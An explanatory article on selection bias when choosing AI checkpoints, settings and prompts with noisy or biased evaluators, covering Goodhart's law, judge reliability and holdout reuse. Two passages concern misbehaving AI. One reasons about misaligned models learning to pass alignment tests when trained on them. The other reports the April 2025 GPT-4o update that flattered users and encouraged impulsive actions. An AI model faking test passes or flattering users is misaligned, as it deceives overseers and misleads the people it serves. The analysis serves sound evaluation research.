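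The researchers trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with three seeds for each combination and ten checkpoints per run. They compared their rule for choosing a checkpoint with four others, including taking the last checkpoint and choosing by average training reward or by reward on a separate validation set. They tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons per training set. By their count, their rule was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12, respectively. On the second training set, choosing by validation reward never came first.

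Those counts somewhat overstate the rule's advantage, because the researchers chose the percentage of questions to keep by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks they report. Judged by highest mean accuracy and counting ties as first places, the rule came first in 8 of 9 comparisons on MATH-500 and in 13 of 27 on the other three benchmarks. With five rules compared, 13 of 27 is still well above the five or six first places expected by chance, although the comparisons aren't independent, because the same checkpoints appear on every benchmark.

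The margins are often small too. For one model, the checkpoints chosen by the rule averaged 55.0% on a set of high-school contest problems, compared with 54.2% for the last checkpoint and 47.5% for the one with the best validation reward. The standard deviations over three seeds were between 2 and 7 points. Given these results, it is reasonable to try the rule on small models when validation takes a lot of compute, but they don't show that it works better than scoring every checkpoint on the same large validation set.

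### Lucky seeds and good recipes

If a developer trains one recipe with several seeds and the top run really is better than the rest, its advantage lies in the weights. Anyone who deploys that model keeps the advantage, but retraining from the recipe with a new seed will lose it.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The weakest run left out the answer line that the scoring program looks for on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Someone deploying one of these models would want one of the two that scored about 76, but the best guess for a fourth run's score is the average of all three, 73.8.

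Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, would want a gain to exceed the variation between seeds of the same setup before concluding that one dataset or hyperparameter setting is better than another.

We can use the normal model to estimate how much of a lead remains after retraining. Suppose the 20 candidates in the running example are hyperparameter settings, each trained once, and that r is 0.75. Suppose also that half the variance in true quality comes from the settings and half from the seeds. The winning model has a true lead of 1.3 points, as before. Its setting accounts for only half of that, so a retrained model would lead the average by about 0.7 points. If the 20 candidates were instead 20 seeds of one setting, the retrained model would have no lead.

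The developer could try fewer settings and train each with several seeds. The table shows three ways to divide the same 20 runs when the aim is to find a good setting. The developer picks the setting with the highest average score. Overstatement here means the measured lead minus the lead a retrained model would achieve.

| Settings | Seeds per setting | Measured lead | Lead after retraining | Overstatement |
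|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In this example, repeating seeds makes the reported lead far more accurate but hardly improves the choice, because it leaves fewer settings to choose from. Repeats would also improve the choice if seeds affected scores more than settings did, as in the 35-billion-parameter case.

Training several seeds takes a lot of compute, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether the variation between a single run's late checkpoints could be a guide instead. They trained ten models with one billion parameters each from different initial weights, and ten more with the data in different orders. If a benchmark's scores varied a lot between late checkpoints, they also tended to vary a lot between these runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can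 therefore get a rough idea of which benchmarks are sensitive to the seed, though the correlation alone doesn't give the size of the seed effect.

The word "seed" can also refer to the randomness in a model's answers, which is a separate matter. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models 20 times on small mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to generate answers. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but their table of results, which covers more models, shows mostly 2 to 9 points on AIME'24 and under 2 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500.

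One of these models averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run, so randomness in the answers accounts for only about a third of the variance. Averaging ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for such small tests, reduces the error from this randomness to 1.5 points but leaves an error of almost 7 points from having only 30 questions. Comparing models on the same questions cancels some but not all of this remaining error.

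Repeated evaluation runs were still enough to reduce some published gains. The developers of the three Open-RS models, which were made by further training the 28.7% model, had reported large improvements. Over ten runs each, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another further trained version, averaged 37.0% and did improve significantly across benchmarks. These runs don't show how a second training run of the same recipe would turn out.

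### Coefficients along a sweep

Seeds have no natural order, so a developer can only average over them. A small change in a coefficient, such as a steering strength or a penalty, usually changes the model only a little. If one value scores 74 while the values on either side score 71, the most likely explanation is noise.

There is some evidence for this smoothness in steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their responses. As they raised the steering strength, responses became steadily less relevant to the user's instruction. The concept's presence rose and then fell when they steered at earlier layers, and rose more or less throughout at later ones. When a gain and a loss change gradually like this, the combined score should have one broad peak.

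A developer can use that shape by fitting a curve through all the scores and choosing the value where the curve is highest. Suppose the candidates are 20 evenly spaced coefficient values, each score has 1 point of individual noise, and true quality follows a parabola. The fitted curve then has a typical error of about 0.4 points, because the fit uses all 20 scores to estimate only three numbers. The error rises to about 0.6 points at the two ends of the range, so a peak there is less reliable.

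The four *Tulu 3* runs with three passes through the data fit this pattern. Their scores climb and then level off as β rises, so a curve fitted to them would give nearly equal scores at β = 10 and β = 15, and the developer could choose between the two values on other grounds.

Fitting a curve of the wrong shape can mislead the developer. A steered model may work well up to some strength and then abruptly produce nonsense. A parabola would blur that sudden drop and could peak too close to it. Averaging each score with its immediate neighbours assumes less about the shape. The developer can also test a suspicious peak by scoring a few nearby values. In a training sweep, the peak may also come from a lucky seed, so the developer has good reason to repeat the run, as the OLMo 2 developers did at their best learning rate.

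Wu and colleagues took ten instructions for each of 500 concepts and generated responses at 14 strengths. A language-model judge rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. To keep the choice of strength from inflating the reported score, they chose the strength on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

The split removes the overstatement but not the selection regret. Five responses per strength are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so the chosen strength must often have been poor. This puts steering at a disadvantage against prompting, which has no strength to choose. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the best steering method 0.543, a gap so wide that poor choices of strength probably explain only part of it.

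In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose one strength per method for all concepts, using the full set of English prompts. They acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because each strength's score is usually an average over hundreds of concepts. The drawback is that every concept gets the same strength, including those that need a higher or lower one.

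The remaining optimism could slightly bias one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, which measured how much of each method's improvement in English carried over to four other languages. Steering methods tended to retain less of their improvement than prompting did. Choosing the steering strength on English prompts would raise these methods' English scores a little, which makes their retention look lower. For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues plot each method's results over a range of strengths, so readers can see the trade-off between the intended effect and the side effects without relying on a single chosen strength.

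## When the evaluator is biased

In the calculations so far, scoring checkpoints on more questions always improved the choice, because each checkpoint's score was correct on average. Many evaluators, such as a judge that overrates long answers, give scores that are wrong even on average.

### Equal and unequal bias

A shared bias leaves the ranking alone, so bias can change the choice only if it differs between candidates. In the simplest case, these differences have nothing to do with quality. Suppose each checkpoint's bias is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation b. When the developer chooses, this bias acts like extra noise that doesn't shrink as the test grows, so the reliability becomes

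s²/(s² + b² + e²)

If b is 1 point in the running example, the bias hardly matters with 500 items. The winner's true lead falls from 0.84 to 0.76 points, because most of the error is noise. With 8,000 items it falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points. Even with unlimited items, the reliability would only reach 0.5, and the winner's score would still be 1.3 points too high on average.

More items still help in this case, though less than they would with an unbiased judge. If the bias is related to quality, more items can make the choice worse.

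### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways selecting for a measure can fail. Causal and adversarial Goodhart require someone to intervene in the system or to game the measure, while the other two require only selection.

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but on its own it is fairly harmless, because the top-scoring candidate still has the highest expected value.

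Extremal Goodhart means that selection reaches candidates for which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because people learned the relation from ordinary cases and simplified it, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. It can also happen because the relation itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write the second case as

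G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

If y is far below x, a candidate that scores just above the value a is much worse than one that scores just below it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Height and basketball ability show both effects. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player in the world is rarely the tallest, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. An example of extremal Goodhart is that anyone who picked players by height alone from a large enough population would end up with someone like Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.

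Choosing the highest proxy score from more candidates can stop helping the goal simply because the range of possible candidates is limited, even if the proxy behaves normally. Suppose the proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables, and no candidate can lie outside a large circle centred on their averages. Choosing the highest proxy score from a few draws gives a good result on the goal. With enough draws, the winner lies close to the point on the circle with the highest proxy score, where the goal is only average.

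Running more seeds of one recipe draws candidates from the same pool, so extreme ones appear slowly. Widening a sweep or lengthening a run deliberately adds extreme candidates. For example, a very high steering strength, a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model or a very late reinforcement-learning checkpoint may produce answers unlike any of those people used to check the judge.

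### A checkpoint that pads its answers

Suppose the developer in the running example adds a 21st checkpoint, from much later in training, that pads its answers with filler. Its true quality is 5 points below the average of the other 20, but the judge gives it 10 extra points for length, so before noise it scores 5 points above their average. The judge scores the other 20 without bias, and all the scores have independent noise of the same size.

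The table shows how often the padded checkpoint wins and the winner's average true quality, in points above or below the average of the 20 ordinary checkpoints.

| Items per checkpoint | Padded checkpoint wins | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality without the padded checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 28% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 500 | 64% | −2.9 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 98% | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% | −5.0 | +1.7 |

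Every increase in test size improves the choice when the padded checkpoint is excluded, but worsens it when that checkpoint is included. At 500 items, the highest score among the ordinary checkpoints averages 4.2 points above their mean, so one of them often outscores the padded one by chance. At 8,000 items, the highest score averages only 2.1 points above the mean, and this almost never happens. Picking one of the 21 checkpoints at random would average −0.2 points, which is better than choosing by score at any of these test sizes.

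Using the same items for every checkpoint also makes the padded checkpoint more likely to win. With 500 items and a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, it wins about 97% of the time, because the shared items cancel noise that might otherwise have let an ordinary checkpoint win.

A larger test makes the problem easier to notice. At 500 items, a score 5 points above the average is 2.2 standard deviations out, which is unremarkable for the best of about 20 candidates. At 8,000 items, it is 4.5 standard deviations out. A developer who read the answers after seeing such a score would probably find the padding, but would release the padded model if they automatically kept the top scorer.

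### When very large errors are common

The padded checkpoint is a single case chosen by hand. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies more generally how quality changes as selection gets stricter, for scores that equal quality plus an independent error. In its model, the developer keeps only candidates that score above a threshold t, then raises t.

The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If quality also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected candidates grows without limit.

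Their second theorem covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires the errors to be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Large errors must also be sufficiently more common than equally large values of quality. (The exact condition is that, for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(quality > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.) Then the expected quality of the selected candidates falls back to the pool's average, so the gain from selecting goes to zero.

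A high score usually arises in the least unlikely way. Among normal errors that exceed 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1% exceed 5. Reaching a high score through extreme quality or extreme error alone is therefore very unlikely, and high-scoring candidates tend to have both fairly high quality and a fairly large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is not much rarer than a large one, so the typical high scorer is an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

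The next table compares the expected quality of the selected candidates in the two cases, in points above average. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in both columns. In one column the errors are normal, and in the other they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavy tails.

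| Score must exceed | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

With heavy tails, the gain peaks when somewhere between one candidate in 10 and one in 20 passes the threshold. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints is about that selective, so heavy tails would do a developer little harm. They would matter in a much larger search. About one candidate in 900 scores above 10, and a threshold that high loses two thirds of the peak gain.

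El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where further selection becomes useless, from strong Goodhart, where it becomes harmful. The heavy-tailed column shows strong Goodhart, since raising the threshold from 4 to 10 lowers quality. They also found an exact borderline case, in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential. Above a certain threshold, higher scores then give no further information about quality, so further selection neither helps nor hurts.

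One suggested rough limit on how hard to select is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Safely selecting the top 1% would then take a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is a warning about heavy tails and is far too strict for normal noise. In the running example, the correlation is only 0.45, and choosing the top scorer still helps.

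Noise from a test of 500 questions is nearly normal because it is an average over many answers. Heavy tails would have to come from bias, for example if a few candidates' outputs triggered a serious flaw in the judge. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores also looked roughly normal on texts written by a chat model, but the result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts and didn't find very large rewards. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only single texts, and checkpoints trained on a reward model could have a different distribution of errors.

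### When the error depends on quality

The reassuring theorem assumes that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this seems false in practice. People usually worry that a proxy works in familiar cases but fails in unfamiliar ones. For example, an expert's rating of a research proposal is a good guide to its merit until someone submits a proposal written to manipulate the expert, and the resulting error does not behave like random noise added to the proposal's merit.

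Weakening the assumption slightly breaks the theorem. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Candidates within 1 point of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all the others perfectly. This evaluator is at least as accurate for every candidate as one that makes the larger errors throughout. As selection gets harder, the winners' expected quality grows without limit under the evaluator with larger errors throughout, but levels off at 1 point above average under this one. Exceptional candidates never get a positive error, so mediocre candidates with large positive errors fill the top places.

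El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but very large errors are most common among the worst candidates. Harder selection then lowers expected quality without limit. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the judge's error at each level of quality would not detect the problem.

Heavy tails aren't necessary for selection to do harm. If quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and e² is the variance of the whole error, the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real becomes

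(s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c)

When c is zero, this is the reliability. It is negative when c is below −s², that is, when the error rises by more than a point, on average, for each point that quality falls. Higher-scoring candidates are then worse on average throughout the range, so even mild selection lowers expected quality.

Suppose all 20 checkpoints pad their answers to different degrees, and each point of quality lost to padding earns 2 extra points from the judge, the same ratio as for the padded checkpoint, which lost 5 points and gained 10. With 2 points of noise, the share is −1/5. The winner's measured lead still averages 4.2 points, but its true quality is 0.8 points worse than the average checkpoint's instead of 0.8 points better. If each lost point earned only half a point from the judge, choosing the top scorer would still help.

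### Measuring the pressure

These results distinguish mild selection from hard selection, so a unit for it is useful. A post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measures selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Choosing the best of K draws moves the distribution by

log K − (K − 1)/K

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The formula follows from the distribution of the winner's percentile in the pool. A random candidate's percentile, u, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of K percentiles has density K × uᴷ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is log K − (K − 1)/K. This holds for any score distribution without ties.

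This is about 2.05 nats for 20 checkpoints and 3.6 for 100. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds at most about 0.7 nats, so choosing among finished candidates increases optimization pressure slowly. Reinforcement learning can apply far more. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, training could typically move a model about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by choosing the best of K responses would take about 60,000 responses.

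The number of nats alone, whether 2 or 10, doesn't show whether a selection is safe. The padded checkpoint wins with only about 2 nats of selection because it was already in the pool. The formula measures only the final choice, and the developer may have applied much more pressure while producing the candidates, perhaps using the same judge.

### Choosing with an evaluator or training on it

A developer with a good evaluator could train on it or reserve it for choosing between models. One argument for reserving it concerns tests for misalignment, where a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas would produce a misaligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. But a misaligned model would need only a small change to pass it.

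If the developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas and discards those that fail the test, then out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes, which is a selection pressure of 1.7 nats. If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, training will probably make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model then passes, but only 10% are aligned.

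The difference is like the one between two ways of finding a French speaker. Someone could ask passers-by to translate a sentence and stop at the first who can. Or they could put up a poster offering a large reward for the translation, and people who speak no French would look the translation up.

The argument depends heavily on the quality of the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass, choosing one that passes raises the chance that it is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The argument also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. If they all share one flaw, trying more of them won't help. Rather than sampling at random until something passes, developers usually look for the highest score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which creates further problems.

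A published reply objects that training on the test also changes how many models are aligned in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (chance an aligned model passes ÷ chance a misaligned model passes)

In the example, this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Training on the test would probably reduce the ratio in brackets, but it might raise the odds before testing, especially if it shaped the model's values while the model was still too weak to fake a pass. If the ratio fell to 1, making the test useless, training would have to produce aligned models more than half the time to beat choosing by the test. If the ratio fell only to 3, more than a quarter of the time would be enough.

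Both sides argue from invented numbers, and which is right depends on how easily training can exploit the test. For an ordinary quality judge that scores longer answers higher, it seems better to keep the judge out of training and use it only to choose checkpoints. Training on the judge's scores pushes every checkpoint towards padding, whereas selection can pick a padded checkpoint only if one has already turned up.

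Some developers use the same judge both to train a model and to choose a checkpoint. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained language models to understand implied meaning, such as a complaint about a creased shirt that is really a request to iron it. The reward during reinforcement learning came mainly from a judge, which was the original model before this training. They saved a checkpoint at every step and chose the one with the highest accuracy on 600 new questions, scored by the same judge with the same passing threshold.

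New questions protect against a checkpoint that has merely memorised the training questions, but not against one that has learned what the judge wrongly accepts, because the judge will accept it again. A checkpoint had some opportunity to learn this, since the judge agreed with people on only 80 of 100 examples, and people rejected 22% of the answers the judge passed.

The final models nonetheless improved on benchmarks that weren't used for training or for choosing checkpoints. The 14-billion-parameter model gained an average of 5.5 points on three benchmarks with fixed answers, where the training judge's preferences couldn't inflate the result. The judge was good enough to produce a real improvement, but the gain doesn't show whether a different evaluator would have chosen a better checkpoint. Park and colleagues had fewer than 100 checkpoints per run and penalised drift from the starting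 model, so the optimisation pressure was probably moderate.

### How well a judge separates close candidates

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this check can mislead. A GPT-5 judge scored four responses from similar models to each of 5,000 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. The judge identified the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

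Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor responses from every model, and both sets of scores were low for those prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs it compared were tied.

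Including deliberately bad responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Rescaling its scores to match the reference more closely also improved the correlation but left its choices almost unchanged, since a rescaling that preserves order can't change which response comes first.

The problem was smaller with a better judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found that GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 0.23 and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. Asking the GPT-5 judge to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised its share of the improvement from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But some of those pairs were very easy, and direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a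 fixed budget.

Choosing between checkpoints is a different task because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so differences in difficulty cancel, and averaging over hundreds of prompts breaks most ties. Landesberg accepts that overall measures of agreement can be suitable for ranking whole models. But the experiment with bad responses applies to checkpoints too. A judge that agrees with people when it compares a strong model with a weak one may be much less reliable when it compares 20 checkpoints from the same run.

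### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

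OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the new model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so users' approval affected both the training and the decision to release. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions,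 and released the model.

OpenAI was choosing between only two models, one new and one old, so selecting the luckiest of many scores can't have been the main problem. The evaluator was biased towards one of them for a reason that had little to do with how well it served people. A larger trial would have measured users' short-term approval more precisely and probably made the company more confident in the wrong choice. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

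OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of using user ratings in training from the effect of relying on users' reactions at release. Training must have come first, since the model already behaved this way when the trial began. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a release over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. These checks help only to the extent that they don't share the bias in user feedback.

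## Reusing one validation set or judge

A developer who scores 20 finished checkpoints and keeps the best uses the selection set for a single choice. Often the developer then uses the scores to decide what to train next. If a low learning rate did well, for example, the developer may train five more models with similar rates and score them on the same items. Adaptive overfitting is overfitting that arises because earlier scores on a selection set influence which candidates are later scored on it.

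### Candidates fixed in advance

Han and colleagues scored about 60 checkpoints of their memory model, but the scores did not influence training, so the run would have produced the same checkpoints with different validation questions. For candidates fixed in this way, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a standard limit on the errors in all their scores at once.

The limit takes two steps to derive. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one candidate's score on n items is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large. Call the allowed chance of failure d, set it equal to 2k × exp(−2ε²n) and solve for ε:

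ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n))

For 60 checkpoints, 500 items and a d of 0.05, the limit is 8.8 points. If the evaluator is unbiased, there is at least a 95% chance that all 60 scores, including the winner's, are within 8.8 points of their true values. With the 128 questions that Han and colleagues used, the limit is 17.4 points.

This limit is cautious. If 60 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent normal noise with a standard error of 2 points, the top score would be only about 4.6 points too high on average. But the limit holds however the candidates' errors are related, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 6,000 checkpoints instead of 60, the limit would be 11.1 points.

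### When scores shape the next candidates

Multiplying by k works only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the scores, but a search uses earlier scores to choose later candidates. The argument still holds if we count every candidate the search could have produced, including those it never reached.

Suppose a developer scores 20 candidates, then makes 20 variants of the winner and scores those too. Any of the first 20 could have won and led to its own 20 variants, so the 40 scored candidates came from 420 possible ones. On 500 items, the limit is 9.9 points, compared with 8.6 for 40 fixed candidates. After ten rounds of 20, it is 18.4 points, compared with 9.5 for 200 fixed candidates. These figures assume that the developer uses only the winner's identity to choose the next variants. If the developer also uses the exact scores, there are more possible candidates.

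Blum and Hardt show how much damage a search can do. They studied Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants submit answers to a set of test questions, and a public leaderboard shows their score on part of the set. When each question has two possible answers, an entrant can raise this score without learning anything about the task:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
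3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the answer key more often than chance, by an amount of order 1/√n. A majority vote adds up these advantages, so the final score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n).

With 500 questions and 500 random sets, a normal approximation gives a final score of about 71%. The best single random set would score about 57%, and the limit for 500 fixed candidates is 10 points. The entrant's accuracy on other questions is still 50%. Rounding the published scores prevents this only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for the 4,000 leaderboard questions in Blum and Hardt's simulation.

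Many developers combine changes that each seemed to help. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who does this. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, with 10,000 variables that were all unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst used the holdout set in only two steps, to check the variables and to score the classifier.

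### How much the scores reveal

The number of rounds matters less than how much the final choice depends on the noise in the scores. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this into a limit on the average overstatement:

average overstatement ≤ σ × √(2I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, if the noise is normal, and I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice. Mutual information measures how much knowing the scores would reduce uncertainty about which candidate the developer chooses. For candidates of fixed quality, only noise makes the scores vary, so the mutual information measures how strongly the noise affects the choice.

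If the developer chooses a candidate before seeing any scores, I is zero and so is the average overstatement. If 20 candidates are equally good and the developer keeps the top scorer, I is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. With 2 points of noise, the limit on the average overstatement is then 4.9 points, while the actual average is 3.7. If one candidate is good enough to win 90% of the time and the other 19 share the remaining wins equally, I falls to 0.62 nats and the limit to 2.2 points.

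The same formula applies to the attack on the leaderboard. The entrant uses only whether each random set scored at least 50%, a yes-or-no answer that carries at most ln 2 nats. This limits the average overstatement from k sets to about 0.59 × √(k/n). The attack achieves about 0.23 × √(k/n), which is within a factor of three of the largest average overstatement possible with k yes-or-no answers.

Russo and Zou's limit applies to the average, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that it doesn't guarantee a small error with high probability in any one search. But it suggests that we can limit the bias in later scores by limiting what earlier ones reveal. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes this idea as the common thread of this research.

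### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a score only when it sets a clear new record. The organiser fixes a step size, such as 1 point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission privately.
2. If it beats the current record by more than one step, publish its score, rounded to the nearest step, as the new record.
3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

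An entrant whose submission doesn't set a record learns only that it didn't. With steps of 1 point, the record can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A short list of the record-setting submissions and their scores therefore describes all the feedback. Blum and Hardt count the possible feedback histories and apply the error bound for fixed candidates to every candidate in them. The error in the published record is then at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k than √(k/n).

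The guarantee is still weak for small tests. With 500 items and 60 submissions, it allows errors of about 40 points even at the best step size. In practice the Ladder does much better. Blum and Hardt's practical version requires a new submission to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two scores. Among 500 random sets of answers, only about seven are expected to set a new record by any margin, so an attacker has a handful of sets to combine instead of about 250. In their simulation, the published score was no further off than expected from picking the best random set.

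The Ladder depends on each entrant having one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Several teams at one company could cause the same problem if they shared a selection set, kept separate records, and compared results.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, lets an analyst ask about any candidate. It compares the candidate's training score with its holdout score:

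1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, return the training score.
2. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The threshold also includes random noise. Together, the two sources of noise ensure that no single holdout example has much effect on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. Only questions that reveal overfitting use up the budget. An analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the holdout set, so the number of questions can be exponential in the number of holdout examples.

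Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the simulation with 10,000 meaningless variables. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They used a threshold of 4 points and less noise than their proof requires. Taken literally, the proof would require about 8 million holdout examples to keep 60 answers within 4 points with 95% probability, even with a budget of one. They say the proof's constants aren't meant for direct use.

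A language model's training score may be a poor estimate of its quality, but Thresholdout can start from any estimate. For example, a developer could search freely on one selection set and use Thresholdout to check the results against a second set.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some language-model systems now run this kind of search on themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models improve their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored the new versions on the same selection set every time and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

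The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages to a bank into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Another 600 items were held out. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses before the runs and used eight seeds for each combination of model and task. The table shows averages in percentage points for selection sets of 16 and 256 items. The overstatement is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

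| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
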